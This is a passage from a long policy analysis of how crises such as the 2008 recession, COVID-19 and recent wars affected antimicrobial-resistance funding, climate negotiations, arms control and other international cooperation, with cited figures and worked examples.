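The effect on international surveillance seems to have been temporary. In 2023, 104 countries reported data to GLASS, compared with 66 in WHO's count from before the pandemic, and 127 had joined by the end of 2024. Participation grew by 44 countries between 2017 and 2019 and by 38 over the following four years. The pandemic may have caused this slowdown, but growth may also have slowed because the countries that found it easiest to report had probably joined first. These totals also don't show how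 good the data are, because a country counts as taking part even if only a few of its hospitals report.

The failure to fund national plans has causes older than COVID-19. In 2023, after the emergency had ended, 11% of countries had funded their plan in the national budget. The draft Abuja Compact puts the share of plans with adequate funding at about 10% in 2026. If COVID-19 had been the main obstacle, the share should have risen as the pandemic receded. The two figures measure slightly different things, and a comparable figure from before 2020 would strengthen the case. But governments had promised this money in 2016, and one upper-middle-income country told the WHO network that it had no national funding for AMR surveillance even before the pandemic.

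Africa has made some progress on planning. The continent's public health agency, Africa CDC, said at the Abuja conference that a third of African countries' plans had been costed, budgeted and monitored. The worldwide figure in 2023 was 29%. In *AMR* (The Sun Nigeria, 2026), Ezeh reports that the agency urged governments to move beyond declarations and fund the plans. According to Paulin-Deschenaux, quoted in Health Policy Watch, health ministries in poorer countries put no domestic money into carrying out their plans.

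Later aid cuts are the biggest new threat to what AMR programmes built over the past decade. A laboratory could take back staff it had lent to the COVID-19 response, but it may have to close if it loses its only funder. Åkerfeldt and colleagues list pressure on budgets after COVID-19 among the reasons donors gave for the cuts. Some of the damage in 2025 and 2026 could therefore be delayed crowding out by COVID-19, although nobody has separated it from the effects of war and politics.

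The earlier funding shortage made the later cuts more dangerous. Countries that had never funded their own AMR plans had little domestic AMR money to lose to COVID-19, but this also left them dependent on foreign donors, who later began to withdraw.

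## What happened to climate cooperation after the 2008 financial crisis and later shocks?

Work on drug-resistant infections has been through one crisis on the scale of COVID-19, but climate cooperation has been through several since 2008, including a financial crash, the pandemic, an energy shortage and a series of wars. The same UN convention and many of the same governments were involved each time, so comparing these episodes can help explain why some shocks did more damage than others.

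### Climate opinion in the recession

The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. Unemployment doubled over the same period, from 5% to 10%.

Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, compared American states to test whether rising unemployment was linked to falling concern about climate change. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents made fewer Google searches for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, rising unemployment in a state was associated with less belief that warming was happening and less support for American action against it. Within California, people in counties with rising unemployment were less likely to call the environment the most important policy issue. Comparing places helps rule out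 national news as the cause, because national news reaches every state at once.

Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, examined more than thirty years of polls and also attributed the fall in concern to the recession. They thought economic insecurity explained it better than the weather, press coverage or party politics.

Other researchers give politicians a larger role. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern about climate change. The state of the economy and signals from political leaders had the largest effects on the index. Press coverage also had an effect, but it largely followed those two factors. In *Public opinion on climate change* (2017), Mildenberger and Leiserowitz interviewed the same people repeatedly and found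 little sign that economic hardship had reduced belief in climate change. They suggested that signals from political leaders better explained changes in belief.

Neither account explains all the evidence. In Pew's polls, belief in warming fell by 8 points among Democrats, 14 among Republicans and 22 among independents. Hostile signals from Republican leaders could explain why belief fell more among Republicans than Democrats, but they less easily explain why it fell most among independents. Concern also fell in Europe, where American politicians have much less influence. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of people who put climate change among the world's most serious problems dropped from 62% in spring 2008 to 47% in late summer 2009.

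The Eurobarometer question measures priorities, as did the British questions that gave the gloomiest results during COVID-19. The recession probably made climate change a lower priority for people. It is much less certain whether it changed their belief in climate change, because the study that followed individuals found little effect.

### Copenhagen

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for rich countries only. Many had hoped for a binding treaty, but on the last day the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political accord. It included a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and invited countries to submit their own targets. Several governments, including those of Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected to the text and to how a few leaders had written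 it, so the conference took note of the accord instead of adopting it.

The recession may have limited what the United States could offer at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. American unemployment had just reached 10%, and opponents of climate legislation could argue that it would raise energy bills and destroy jobs. In June the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cap emissions by only 219 votes to 212, and the Senate never voted on it. President Obama's offer in Copenhagen, a 17% cut from 2005 levels by 2020, was in line with that bill, and he had little prospect of getting anything stronger through Congress.

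The main dispute in climate negotiations began well before the 2008 financial crisis. In 1997, during an economic boom, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that limited American emissions without requiring developing countries to limit theirs. Developing countries argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first. Negotiators were still having this argument in 2009.

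Countries' positions in Copenhagen didn't match how badly the recession had hurt them. China's economy grew by about 9% in 2009 and India's by about 8%, yet both resisted binding limits. Two complaints about the talks also had little to do with the economy. The writer Mark Lynas, who attended the final negotiations with the Maldives delegation, reported in the Guardian that China even insisted on removing the rich countries' own target for 2050. Others blamed the Danish hosts, whose leaked draft convinced many developing countries that a rich minority had already settled the outcome.

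In Cancún in 2010, governments formally adopted most of what the Copenhagen Accord had contained, even though American unemployment was still above 9%. In Paris in 2015, they avoided the old dispute over targets by letting each country set its own. The recession may well have weakened the American offer in Copenhagen, but a binding treaty would probably have failed even without the recession.

### Green stimulus and the $100 billion pledge

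The financial crisis also brought new money for the climate. Governments wanted to spend quickly to create jobs, and some chose railways, insulation and wind farms. Robins, Clover and Singh (2009), in a report for the bank HSBC called *A Climate for Recovery*, counted about $430 billion of green measures in stimulus plans worth $2.8 trillion, or 15% of the total. The share varied widely:

| | Stimulus plan | Green measures | Green share |
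|---|---|---|---|
| China | $586 billion | $221 billion | 38% |
| United States | $972 billion | $112 billion | 12% |
| South Korea | $38 billion | $31 billion | 81% |

These figures overstate what the crisis added. Most of China's green total was for railways and the electricity grid, some of which China would have built anyway. The other 85% of the money also helped to revive economies that ran on fossil fuels. *Rapid growth in CO2 emissions after the 2008–2009 global financial crisis* (Peters et al., 2012) found that emissions fell by 1.4% in 2009 and then rose by 5.9% in 2010.

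In Copenhagen, rich countries also promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. They did so in the worst year of the recession, which suggests that the crisis did not prevent climate commitments. But the promise was easy to make because the full amount was not due for eleven years.

By the OECD's count, climate finance reached $83.3 billion in 2020, missing that year's $100 billion target, and did not pass $100 billion until 2022. COVID-19 was not the main reason for the shortfall. Climate finance was already about $20 billion below the target in 2019, a year before the deadline, and it kept rising during the pandemic. Oxfam argues that the official count greatly exaggerates the support, because it includes loans at full value and projects that are only partly about the climate.

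### A collapse in the EU carbon price

The recession did its most measurable damage to the EU's carbon market. Since 2005, power stations and factories have had to hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of allowances, and companies trade them. The price gives companies a reason to cut emissions, because they can sell any allowances they don't need.

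The EU fixed the number of emission allowances years in advance, but demand for them depends on how much factories produce. Suppose the EU issues 100 allowances, each covering one tonne, and expects companies to emit 110 tonnes if they do nothing. Companies must cut 10 tonnes, so allowances are valuable. If a recession reduces emissions to 98 tonnes, companies can comply without doing anything and have two allowances left over. They can save these for later years, which keeps the price above zero but makes future cuts less urgent.

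The price of an EU emissions allowance fell from almost €30 in mid-2008 to about €8 in early 2009, recovered partly, and fell below €5 in 2013. By then companies held around two billion surplus allowances, roughly a year's supply. The overall limit on emissions remained in force, but by lowering the price, the recession removed much of the reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

The recession was only one cause of the fall in the EU carbon price. In *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, Koch, Fuss and colleagues (2014) tested three possible causes: the weak economy, the growth of renewable power, and cheap carbon credits from abroad. Only economic activity and the growth of wind and solar power reliably helped to explain price changes, and about 90% of the variation remained unexplained. Expectations about politics probably account for some of the rest. In April 2013 the European Parliament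 narrowly rejected a plan to delay the sale of some allowances, and the price fell by around 40% that day.

Parliament later accepted the plan, and the EU held back 900 million allowances between 2014 and 2016. A permanent mechanism, the Market Stability Reserve, began operating in 2019. When the surplus exceeds 833 million allowances, the reserve withdraws a fixed share of it by reducing the number for sale. Governments had first agreed on 12% a year but doubled the rate before the reserve opened. Starting from a surplus of two billion, with nothing else changing, the surplus after n years would be:

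- at 12% a year, 2,000 × 0.88ⁿ million, which falls below 833 million after seven years;
- at 24% a year, 2,000 × 0.76ⁿ million, which falls below it after four.

COVID-19 lockdowns cut the EU carbon price from about €25 to €15 in March 2020, but it was back above €25 by the summer. After 2008, the price had taken about eleven years to regain its earlier level. The market had the reserve in 2020, but the economy also recovered faster and traders expected the EU to adopt a stricter emissions target.

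### The European Green Deal during COVID-19

The European Commission announced the Green Deal, its plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, in December 2019. Three months later, much of Europe was in lockdown. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, said the EU should forget the Green Deal and concentrate on the virus.

The EU strengthened its climate commitments during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020 its leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion for recovery and to devote 30% of that fund and the seven-year budget to the climate. Under the main recovery scheme, each country had to spend at least 37% of its money on climate measures and show that none of its projects would significantly harm the environment. In December the leaders raised the EU's 2030 target from a 40% cut in emissions to a 55% cut, relative to 1990 levels, and a law made the new target binding in 2021.

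In 2024 the European Court of Auditors estimated that the Commission had overstated the scheme's climate spending by at least €34.5 billion. But the spending rule still required governments that wanted the money to propose climate projects, which gave reluctant countries such as the Czech Republic a reason to take part.

Few governments elsewhere attached such conditions. *Are We Building Back Better?* (2021), by O'Callaghan and Murdock, found that only 18% of the long-term recovery spending announced by the 50 largest economies in 2020 was green, barely more than the share HSBC had counted in 2009. The green share fell to 2.5% when emergency support such as wage subsidies was included.

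### The energy crisis of 2022

Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021. After invading Ukraine, it cut most of its pipeline supplies to Europe, and gas prices rose to several times their usual level. Unlike the pandemic, this crisis directly concerned fossil fuels, so almost any response would affect the climate.

Some of the responses were clearly bad for the climate. Germany brought coal plants out of reserve and built its first terminal for liquefied gas in less than a year. It also secured gas from Qatar for at least 15 years from 2026, well beyond the emergency. Governments held down energy bills, and the International Energy Agency estimated that worldwide subsidies for using fossil fuels passed $1 trillion for the first time. The EU raised €20 billion for its emergency energy plan by selling carbon allowances, most of them taken from a fund for clean technology and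 the rest sold earlier than planned.

The same shortage also made renewable power more attractive, because it doesn't depend on Russian fuel. The EU sped up permits for new projects and raised its 2030 target for renewables from 32% of energy use to 42.5%. According to the industry group SolarPower Europe, the EU installed 47% more solar capacity in 2022 than the year before. The International Energy Agency raised its five-year forecast for renewables worldwide by nearly 30%.

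The return to coal was brief. The energy research group Ember found that the EU's coal power rose by 7% in 2022 but fell by 26% in 2023, when emissions from electricity dropped by a record 19%. New wind and solar farms explain only part of that drop, because high prices and weak industry also reduced demand for electricity. The long-term gas contracts will still be in force after this fall in emissions.

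International talks continued with mixed results. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 over Taiwan. At COP27 that November, governments agreed to create a fund for countries damaged by climate disasters but could not agree to phase down all fossil fuels. A year later at COP28, with wars under way in Ukraine and Gaza, they called for a transition away from fossil fuels for the first time.

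### COP31 in Antalya

The next major test of climate cooperation came in November 2026, when nearly 200 countries met for COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran that February, and energy prices had risen steeply. Matt McDonald, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, argued in BusinessGreen's *Wars and cost of living have pushed climate change off the priority list* (2026) that such pressures had hampered the summit from the start.

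COP31 ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overarching agreement. Turkey held the presidency and Australia led the negotiations. Their proposed text, the Antalya Pact, reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and included a target for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. But it did not explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries were also unhappy with how little progress it made on finance, including on a proposed $120 billion for adapting to climate change.

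Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the COP31 negotiations, described the background as "the most complicated and fraught geopolitical environment in living memory". Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also blamed difficult geopolitical times. Both had an interest in this explanation. Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026) reports that opposition politicians in Australia were blaming Bowen and that the Times attributed the collapse to diplomatic blunders.

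The dispute over fossil fuels had also nearly caused the previous conference to fail. At COP30 in Brazil, three months before the Iran war began, more than 80 countries reportedly wanted a plan for phasing out fossil fuels and several producers refused to accept one, as Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* recounts. The Brazilian hosts left the plan out of the agreed text and launched a voluntary one instead. In Antalya, the EU and its allies would not accept another text without a clear commitment on fossil fuels. Two commentaries disagree about who was to blame for the collapse, but neither explanation depends on the war. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out. It was written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. *COP31*, from the British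 climate think tank ECIU, blames the hosts for leaving fossil fuels out under pressure from countries such as Saudi Arabia.

Halfway through COP31, countries were also divided over other issues in the climate talks themselves: who should pay, when scientists should publish their next major assessment, and whether to have an overarching agreement at all, according to Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026).

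Nuttall (2026), in *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks*, points to the absence of the United States as another possible cause of the talks' failure. President Trump ordered the US out of the Paris Agreement in January 2025, more than a year before the Iran war, so the war cannot have crowded out US participation.

The wars may have done more damage to climate finance. European governments cut aid while they rearmed, which left them with less to offer developing countries in return for stronger commitments on fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that diplomats complained of weakened trust at the preparatory talks in June. Finance was one of the main sources of tension there, but it had also been a main source at many earlier conferences. The June talks also took place after the war began, so they cannot show what negotiations would have been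 like without it.

On this evidence, the wars and the cost of living made agreement harder, but the dispute over fossil fuels could have defeated the pact without them. Placing more blame on the wars and the cost of living would require evidence that particular governments changed their positions after February 2026 because of energy prices or the fighting. The public explanations from Bowen and Albanese do not show this.

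The failure was also only partial. Governments adopted decisions on adaptation, technology and support for workers affected by the move away from fossil fuels, though Chatterjee and Kung consider many of them weak. Under the convention's rules, several unfinished subjects automatically go onto the next conference's agenda. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to the electricity target, according to Carbon Brief, and ECIU counted at least 27 countries that had made or were making plans to move away from fossil fuels.

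### Why some climate work survived

Rules that are already law, or close to becoming law, seem to survive a crisis better than commitments that governments still have to negotiate. EU leaders approved a package of climate laws in December 2008, three months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Italy and Poland had threatened to block it because of the crisis. They won concessions for their industries, but the package kept its target of cutting emissions by 20%. The Commission had proposed the package that January, before the worst of the crash, so governments already had a finished plan to defend.

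A law protects climate policy less if it depends on continuing payments. Spain had guaranteed high prices for renewable electricity, but during its debt crisis it cut payments to existing solar farms and, in 2012, suspended support for new projects. In the United States, Congress passed large tax credits for clean energy in 2022, but in 2025, after the Republicans took control, it ended many of them ahead of schedule. That reversal followed an election rather than an emergency, but it shows that a law offers little protection when only a narrow majority supports it.

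Attaching climate conditions to crisis money worked well in the EU because governments badly wanted the money. It also helped that the Green Deal was ready when the EU was deciding how to use the recovery fund. The $100 billion climate finance pledge set a total but not each country's share, so no individual government was responsible for the shortfall.

It also helps if protecting the climate solves part of the crisis. Insulating homes created jobs in 2009, and solar panels reduced the need for Russian gas in 2022. McDonald sees something similar in 2026, with high oil prices encouraging people to buy electric cars. Such a crisis can speed up climate action even if voters and ministers pay less attention to the climate. But a government short of energy may be able to get gas sooner than wind power, and in 2022 many governments bought both.

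The EU had strong laws, conditions on its recovery money and a shortage of fossil fuels, so we cannot tell from its experience how much each contributed. It is also rich and can borrow cheaply. Measures that protect climate policy at home may not help in negotiations with other countries. Chatterjee and Kung report that in Antalya, one developing country accused the EU of hypocrisy for demanding an end to fossil fuels after turning to Africa for gas.

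## How does a crisis damage the trust that other agreements need?

Governments rarely see everything that other governments do, so most agreements depend on some confidence that the other side will keep its promises. A crisis can destroy that confidence, and the damage can persist after attention returns to other risks. By 2022, COVID-19 surges affected tweets about the climate much less than in 2020, but quarrels from the pandemic were still delaying health cooperation in 2025.

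Trust between governments is hard to measure, so researchers mostly infer it from what governments stop doing. A crisis can damage it by three routes:

- Blame: one government holds another responsible for the crisis and doubts what it says afterwards.
- Retaliation: a government punishes a rival by stopping work on something else. This is a form of issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one matter depend on what happens in another.
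- Lost contact: meetings and inspections stop, so each side knows less about what the other is doing.

An invented arms agreement shows why losing trust and inspections together is so harmful. Suppose a state gains 10 if its rival complies, loses 40 if the rival secretly cheats, and gets 0 if it stays out. If p is the probability it gives to the rival complying, then:

value of the agreement = 10p − 40(1 − p)

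When p is 0.9, the agreement is worth 5. If a crisis lowers p to 0.7, the value falls to −5 and the state is better off leaving. But if inspectors can catch cheating early enough to cut the loss from 40 to 10, the agreement is still worth 4 when p is 0.7. Inspections let states that distrust each other keep an agreement, so a crisis that stops inspections can end agreements that would have survived the loss of trust alone.

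The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that catastrophes make war more likely and that war makes rivals less willing to compromise. It also considers whether a common danger could instead bring enemies together, but treats this as very speculative. Its evidence comes mostly from general history, but cases since 2020 allow a closer look.

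### Blame for COVID-19

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin of the virus. China's ambassador warned that Chinese consumers might boycott Australian goods, and over the following months China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other products. It officially attributed the restrictions to problems such as unfair pricing. It kept its duties on barley until August 2023 and on wine until March 2024.

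The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 never got the access it needed. A team convened by WHO visited Wuhan in early 2021, but that July China rejected a proposal for a further phase that would have included audits of the city's laboratories. In June 2025, two years after WHO declared the emergency over, its scientific advisers reported that China still had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients. They also lacked details about the animals in Wuhan's markets and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. Without this information, they could not rule out either an infected animal or a laboratory accident as the source.

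The dispute also damaged WHO, which many countries rely on for work on other diseases. President Trump accused it of helping China mislead the world and began withdrawing the United States in July 2020. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump ordered it again in January 2025, listing WHO's handling of COVID-19 among his reasons, and the United States left a year later.

Health cooperation between the United States and China was already shrinking before the pandemic, however. The US public health agency, the CDC, had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 over the previous three years. And after SARS, another coronavirus, spread in 2002–03, the two countries expanded their joint work on infectious diseases, even though Chinese officials had initially concealed the outbreak. Relations between them were much better then, which suggests that blame does most harm when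 governments already see each other as rivals.

### Vaccines and the pandemic agreement

The main grievance between rich and poor countries was access to vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them, had aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not deliver its first billion until January 2022. Meanwhile, rich countries had bought enough to offer their citizens boosters. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to waive patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Governments agreed on a much narrower measure in June 2022, after the worst shortages were over. Benedict, Kane and colleagues (2021) report in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* that scientists had worked together effectively during the pandemic but that the hoped-for new era of global cooperation had not followed.

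These grievances affect how countries will respond to the next outbreak. Vaccine makers need samples and genetic data from the places where a new disease appears. When South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A health minister who remembers the bans and the vaccine shortage has less reason to share data promptly.

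WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, a year late. Under its main bargain, countries would share samples and data, and participating manufacturers would make about a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic. But governments could not agree on how this would work, so they left the details to an annex that they had to finish before any country could sign.

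This dispute predates COVID-19. Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples by early 2007 because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. The pandemic gave many more governments the same complaint. It also made them willing to negotiate a treaty, so its overall effect on this cooperation could still be positive.

### China's response to a visit to Taiwan

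Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2–3 August 2022. China regards the island as its territory and had warned her not to go. Two days after she left, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) listed eight forms of cooperation with the United States that China would cancel or suspend. Three were military channels, four concerned crime, drugs and migration, and the last was talks on climate change.

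| Talks that China stopped | When they resumed | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | July 2023 | 11 |
| Work against illegal drugs | November 2023 | 15 |
| Defence policy | January 2024 | 17 |
| Safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 |
| Calls between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 |

Presidents Biden and Xi allowed their climate teams to resume formal talks in November 2022, but CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China* dates the official restart to the American climate envoy's trip to Beijing the following July. At a summit in California in November 2023, the two leaders agreed to restore the military channels and cooperation against illegal drugs, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The defence policy talks took place on 8–9 January 2024, according to Kuramitsu's *China,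 U.S. Restore Military Communications* (2024), and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports that the maritime talks took place in Hawaii that April. The commanders responsible for the South China Sea did not speak until September (Bloomberg's *Chinese US Military Chiefs for South China Sea Hold Call* (2024)).

The suspension delayed the climate talks by about a year. Senior officials and experts were supposed to start discussing clean electricity, methane and city climate policies in September 2022, according to Climate Home News' *Under record heatwave, US and China “unstick” climate talks* (2023). S&P Global (2023) reports that the break significantly delayed the plans in the countries' earlier joint statements. Whether the suspension raised emissions is much less clear. In 2023 China was on course to install more solar power than the United States had installed in its entire history,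 so China's climate policy did not depend on the talks.

Losing the military channels was potentially more dangerous. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China's defence minister then declined a call from the US defence secretary. The incident also led the US secretary of state to postpone a visit to Beijing until June, which shows how a second quarrel can prolong the damage from the first.

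Part of the gap in military contact came before the Taiwan dispute. The two militaries' defence policy talks in January 2024 were their first in person since January 2020, just before COVID-19 spread around the world.

China used the same tactic over nuclear weapons. China and the United States held their first arms control talks in nearly five years in November 2023. China then declined to continue them because the United States was sending arms to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

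### The end of New START

The 2010 New START treaty, the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Satellite images can show missile silos but not how many warheads are inside a missile, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications about their forces, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

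The inspections stopped before the war, when the United States and Russia agreed in March 2020 to pause them because of COVID-19. The pause was meant to last until 1 May but continued, and each country made only two inspections that year (SIPRI). In August 2022, when the United States announced that it wanted to inspect a Russian site, Russia closed all its sites to inspectors. Russia said sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, which the US government denied.

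Inspections never resumed. Between 2020 and 2025 the two countries made four of the 216 that the treaty allowed.

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. The Russian foreign ministry called arms control "inseparable from the geopolitical, military, and strategic reality" and accused the United States of seeking Russia's strategic defeat in Ukraine. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos 2023) quotes the analyst Heather Williams, who thought Russia was probably trying, unsuccessfully, to make Washington stop supporting Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped supplying data about its forces. The United States withheld its own data in March, voluntarily published its warhead totals in May, and ended its daily notifications in June.

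American officials had also linked the issues. They paused a separate dialogue on nuclear stability after the invasion and later made resuming inspections the first step towards new talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

The pandemic probably made it easier for Russia to block inspections, because refusing to restart them was a smaller step than expelling inspectors who were already at work. But Russia later suspended the whole treaty, so it might well have expelled inspectors even without the pandemic.

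The war in Ukraine does less to explain why New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the United States and Russia had used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). His administration wanted a new treaty that included China and also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons. His first administration had tried to bring China into talks in 2020, before the invasion, and China had refused because its arsenal was much smaller.

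On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that they had suspended in 2021 (PBS News' *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*). Russia has said it will keep to the treaty's limits for as long as the United States does. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that by September there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers.

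On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

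### The Arctic Council

The Arctic Council brings together eight countries and six Indigenous organisations to work on the environment and sustainable development. Its founders excluded military security from its work in 1996, but this did not protect it from disputes between members. On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven member countries stopped taking part. Their *Joint statement on the limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation*, published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, said Russia had violated the principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity.

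The work came back slowly:

- In June 2022 the seven restarted projects that did not involve Russia.
- In August 2023 all eight agreed that experts could resume work in writing.
- In early 2024 they allowed the working groups to meet online. ArcticToday's *The Arctic Council with new decisive step forward* reports that Russia had just suspended its payments to the council.
- In 2025, under Denmark, the council announced its first new projects since the invasion.

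In March 2026, the other seven members of the Arctic Council still ruled out political contact with Russia through the council, according to Balton and Haig's *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (2026). The Belfer Center's *Arctic Governance, Geopolitics, and Security* notes that the working groups could not meet in person either, which has greatly hampered their projects. When the council turned 30 that September, Kommersant's *Семь бед, один совет* (2026) described much of its work as frozen. Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline and much of the region's permafrost, so scientists elsewhere cannot fully make up for the missing Russian measurements.

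Practical work on emergencies that can cross borders, such as oil spills, fared better. In March 2024 Russia joined an online exercise simulating a large oil spill off Norway and offered help, which the organisers accepted (Gulf Today's *Limited West Russia cooperation in Arctic* (2024)).

### Cooperation that survived

The International Space Station kept operating after the invasion of Ukraine, even though the head of Russia's space agency threatened to end the partnership. In July 2022 the American and Russian agencies agreed to keep carrying each other's crew members, and Russia later committed to the station until 2028. The two countries depend on each other to run the station, because Russian engines provide most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit and American solar panels supply most of its electricity.

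A joint Mars mission between the European Space Agency and Russia had no such protection. The agency suspended it in March 2022, six months before launch, and later ended it. Unlike an occupied space station, Europe's rover could be stored while Europe looked for another rocket.

Cooperation against smallpox lasted through much of the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication programme in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led WHO's intensified campaign from 1967. Work continued during the Vietnam War and after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

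Eradicating smallpox would let the United States and the Soviet Union stop vaccinating their own people, and neither had to give up a military advantage for it. WHO's teams could also check progress by looking for cases, without relying on what either government reported. This mattered because the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. The vaccination campaign succeeded, but it neither needed nor built trust between the two countries about biological weapons.

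Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have worked in Ukraine during the war. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022. An IAEA team crossed the front line to reach it that September, and some inspectors stayed to begin a permanent presence. They have had trouble getting into parts of the plant, and fighting has delayed staff rotations. Even so, in October 2025 the agency arranged local ceasefires so that engineers could repair power lines needed for cooling.

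Ukraine and Russia both had reasons to accept the inspectors. A radioactive leak could harm people on either side, and each side accuses the other of attacking the plant and wants a witness. But after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran accused the same agency, the IAEA, of preparing the way for the attack and suspended cooperation. Inspectors left the country within weeks. The agency's technical experience and neutrality did not protect its access once Iran thought inspections helped an enemy.

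Mutual dependence seems to have protected cooperation better than a technical subject did, since the Arctic Council's work was also technical and was still disrupted. The space station and the Zaporizhzhia plant would both have quickly become dangerous if one side had refused to cooperate. The smallpox campaign fits this explanation less well, because stopping it would not have caused an immediate disaster for either superpower. These are also only a few well-known successes, and failures that got little attention are easier to miss.

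### Can governments keep shared dangers separate?

American officials argued for keeping shared dangers separate from other disputes with both Russia and China. The Arms Control Association reports that a spokesperson said in 2022 that nuclear inspections "must continue, even where geopolitical tensions are high". When Russia suspended New START, Secretary of State Antony Blinken offered to discuss nuclear limits regardless of what else was happening between the two countries. A nuclear accident or a warming climate harms both countries whether or not they are on good terms. Inspections are most useful when relations are bad, because each side then doubts the other most.

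The main argument against separation is that it gives up bargaining power. Suppose climate talks are worth 8 to one country and 3 to another. The second country may be able to win a concession by threatening to end the talks, because it would lose 3 while the first would lose 8. If it promised never to interrupt them, it would give up that advantage. The country that values the talks more therefore has the most to gain from separation, so if it proposes the idea, its rival has reason to see the proposal as self-interested.

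According to CSIS, the United States wanted to insulate climate talks from the wider relationship with China, and China explicitly resisted. Chinese state media said the talks "cannot be separated" from that relationship and told the United States to handle Taiwan properly. Western governments also chose not to insulate cooperation in the Arctic, where carrying on as usual could have suggested that invading a neighbour had few consequences.

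Issue linkage achieved little in the short run. The United States kept selling arms to Taiwan and supporting Ukraine, and the pause in the Arctic Council did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine. But a penalty may discourage the next offence. In April 2023 Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California rather than Taipei. The lost climate talks are a less likely reason for this than fear that China would repeat the large military exercises it held around Taiwan after Pelosi's visit.

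Rival governments have sometimes kept nuclear diplomacy separate from a crisis when both wanted an agreement. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Soviet leaders still received President Nixon in Moscow that month and signed SALT I, the first agreement limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear missiles. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote on the next treaty, SALT II, which never took effect. Both countries still broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

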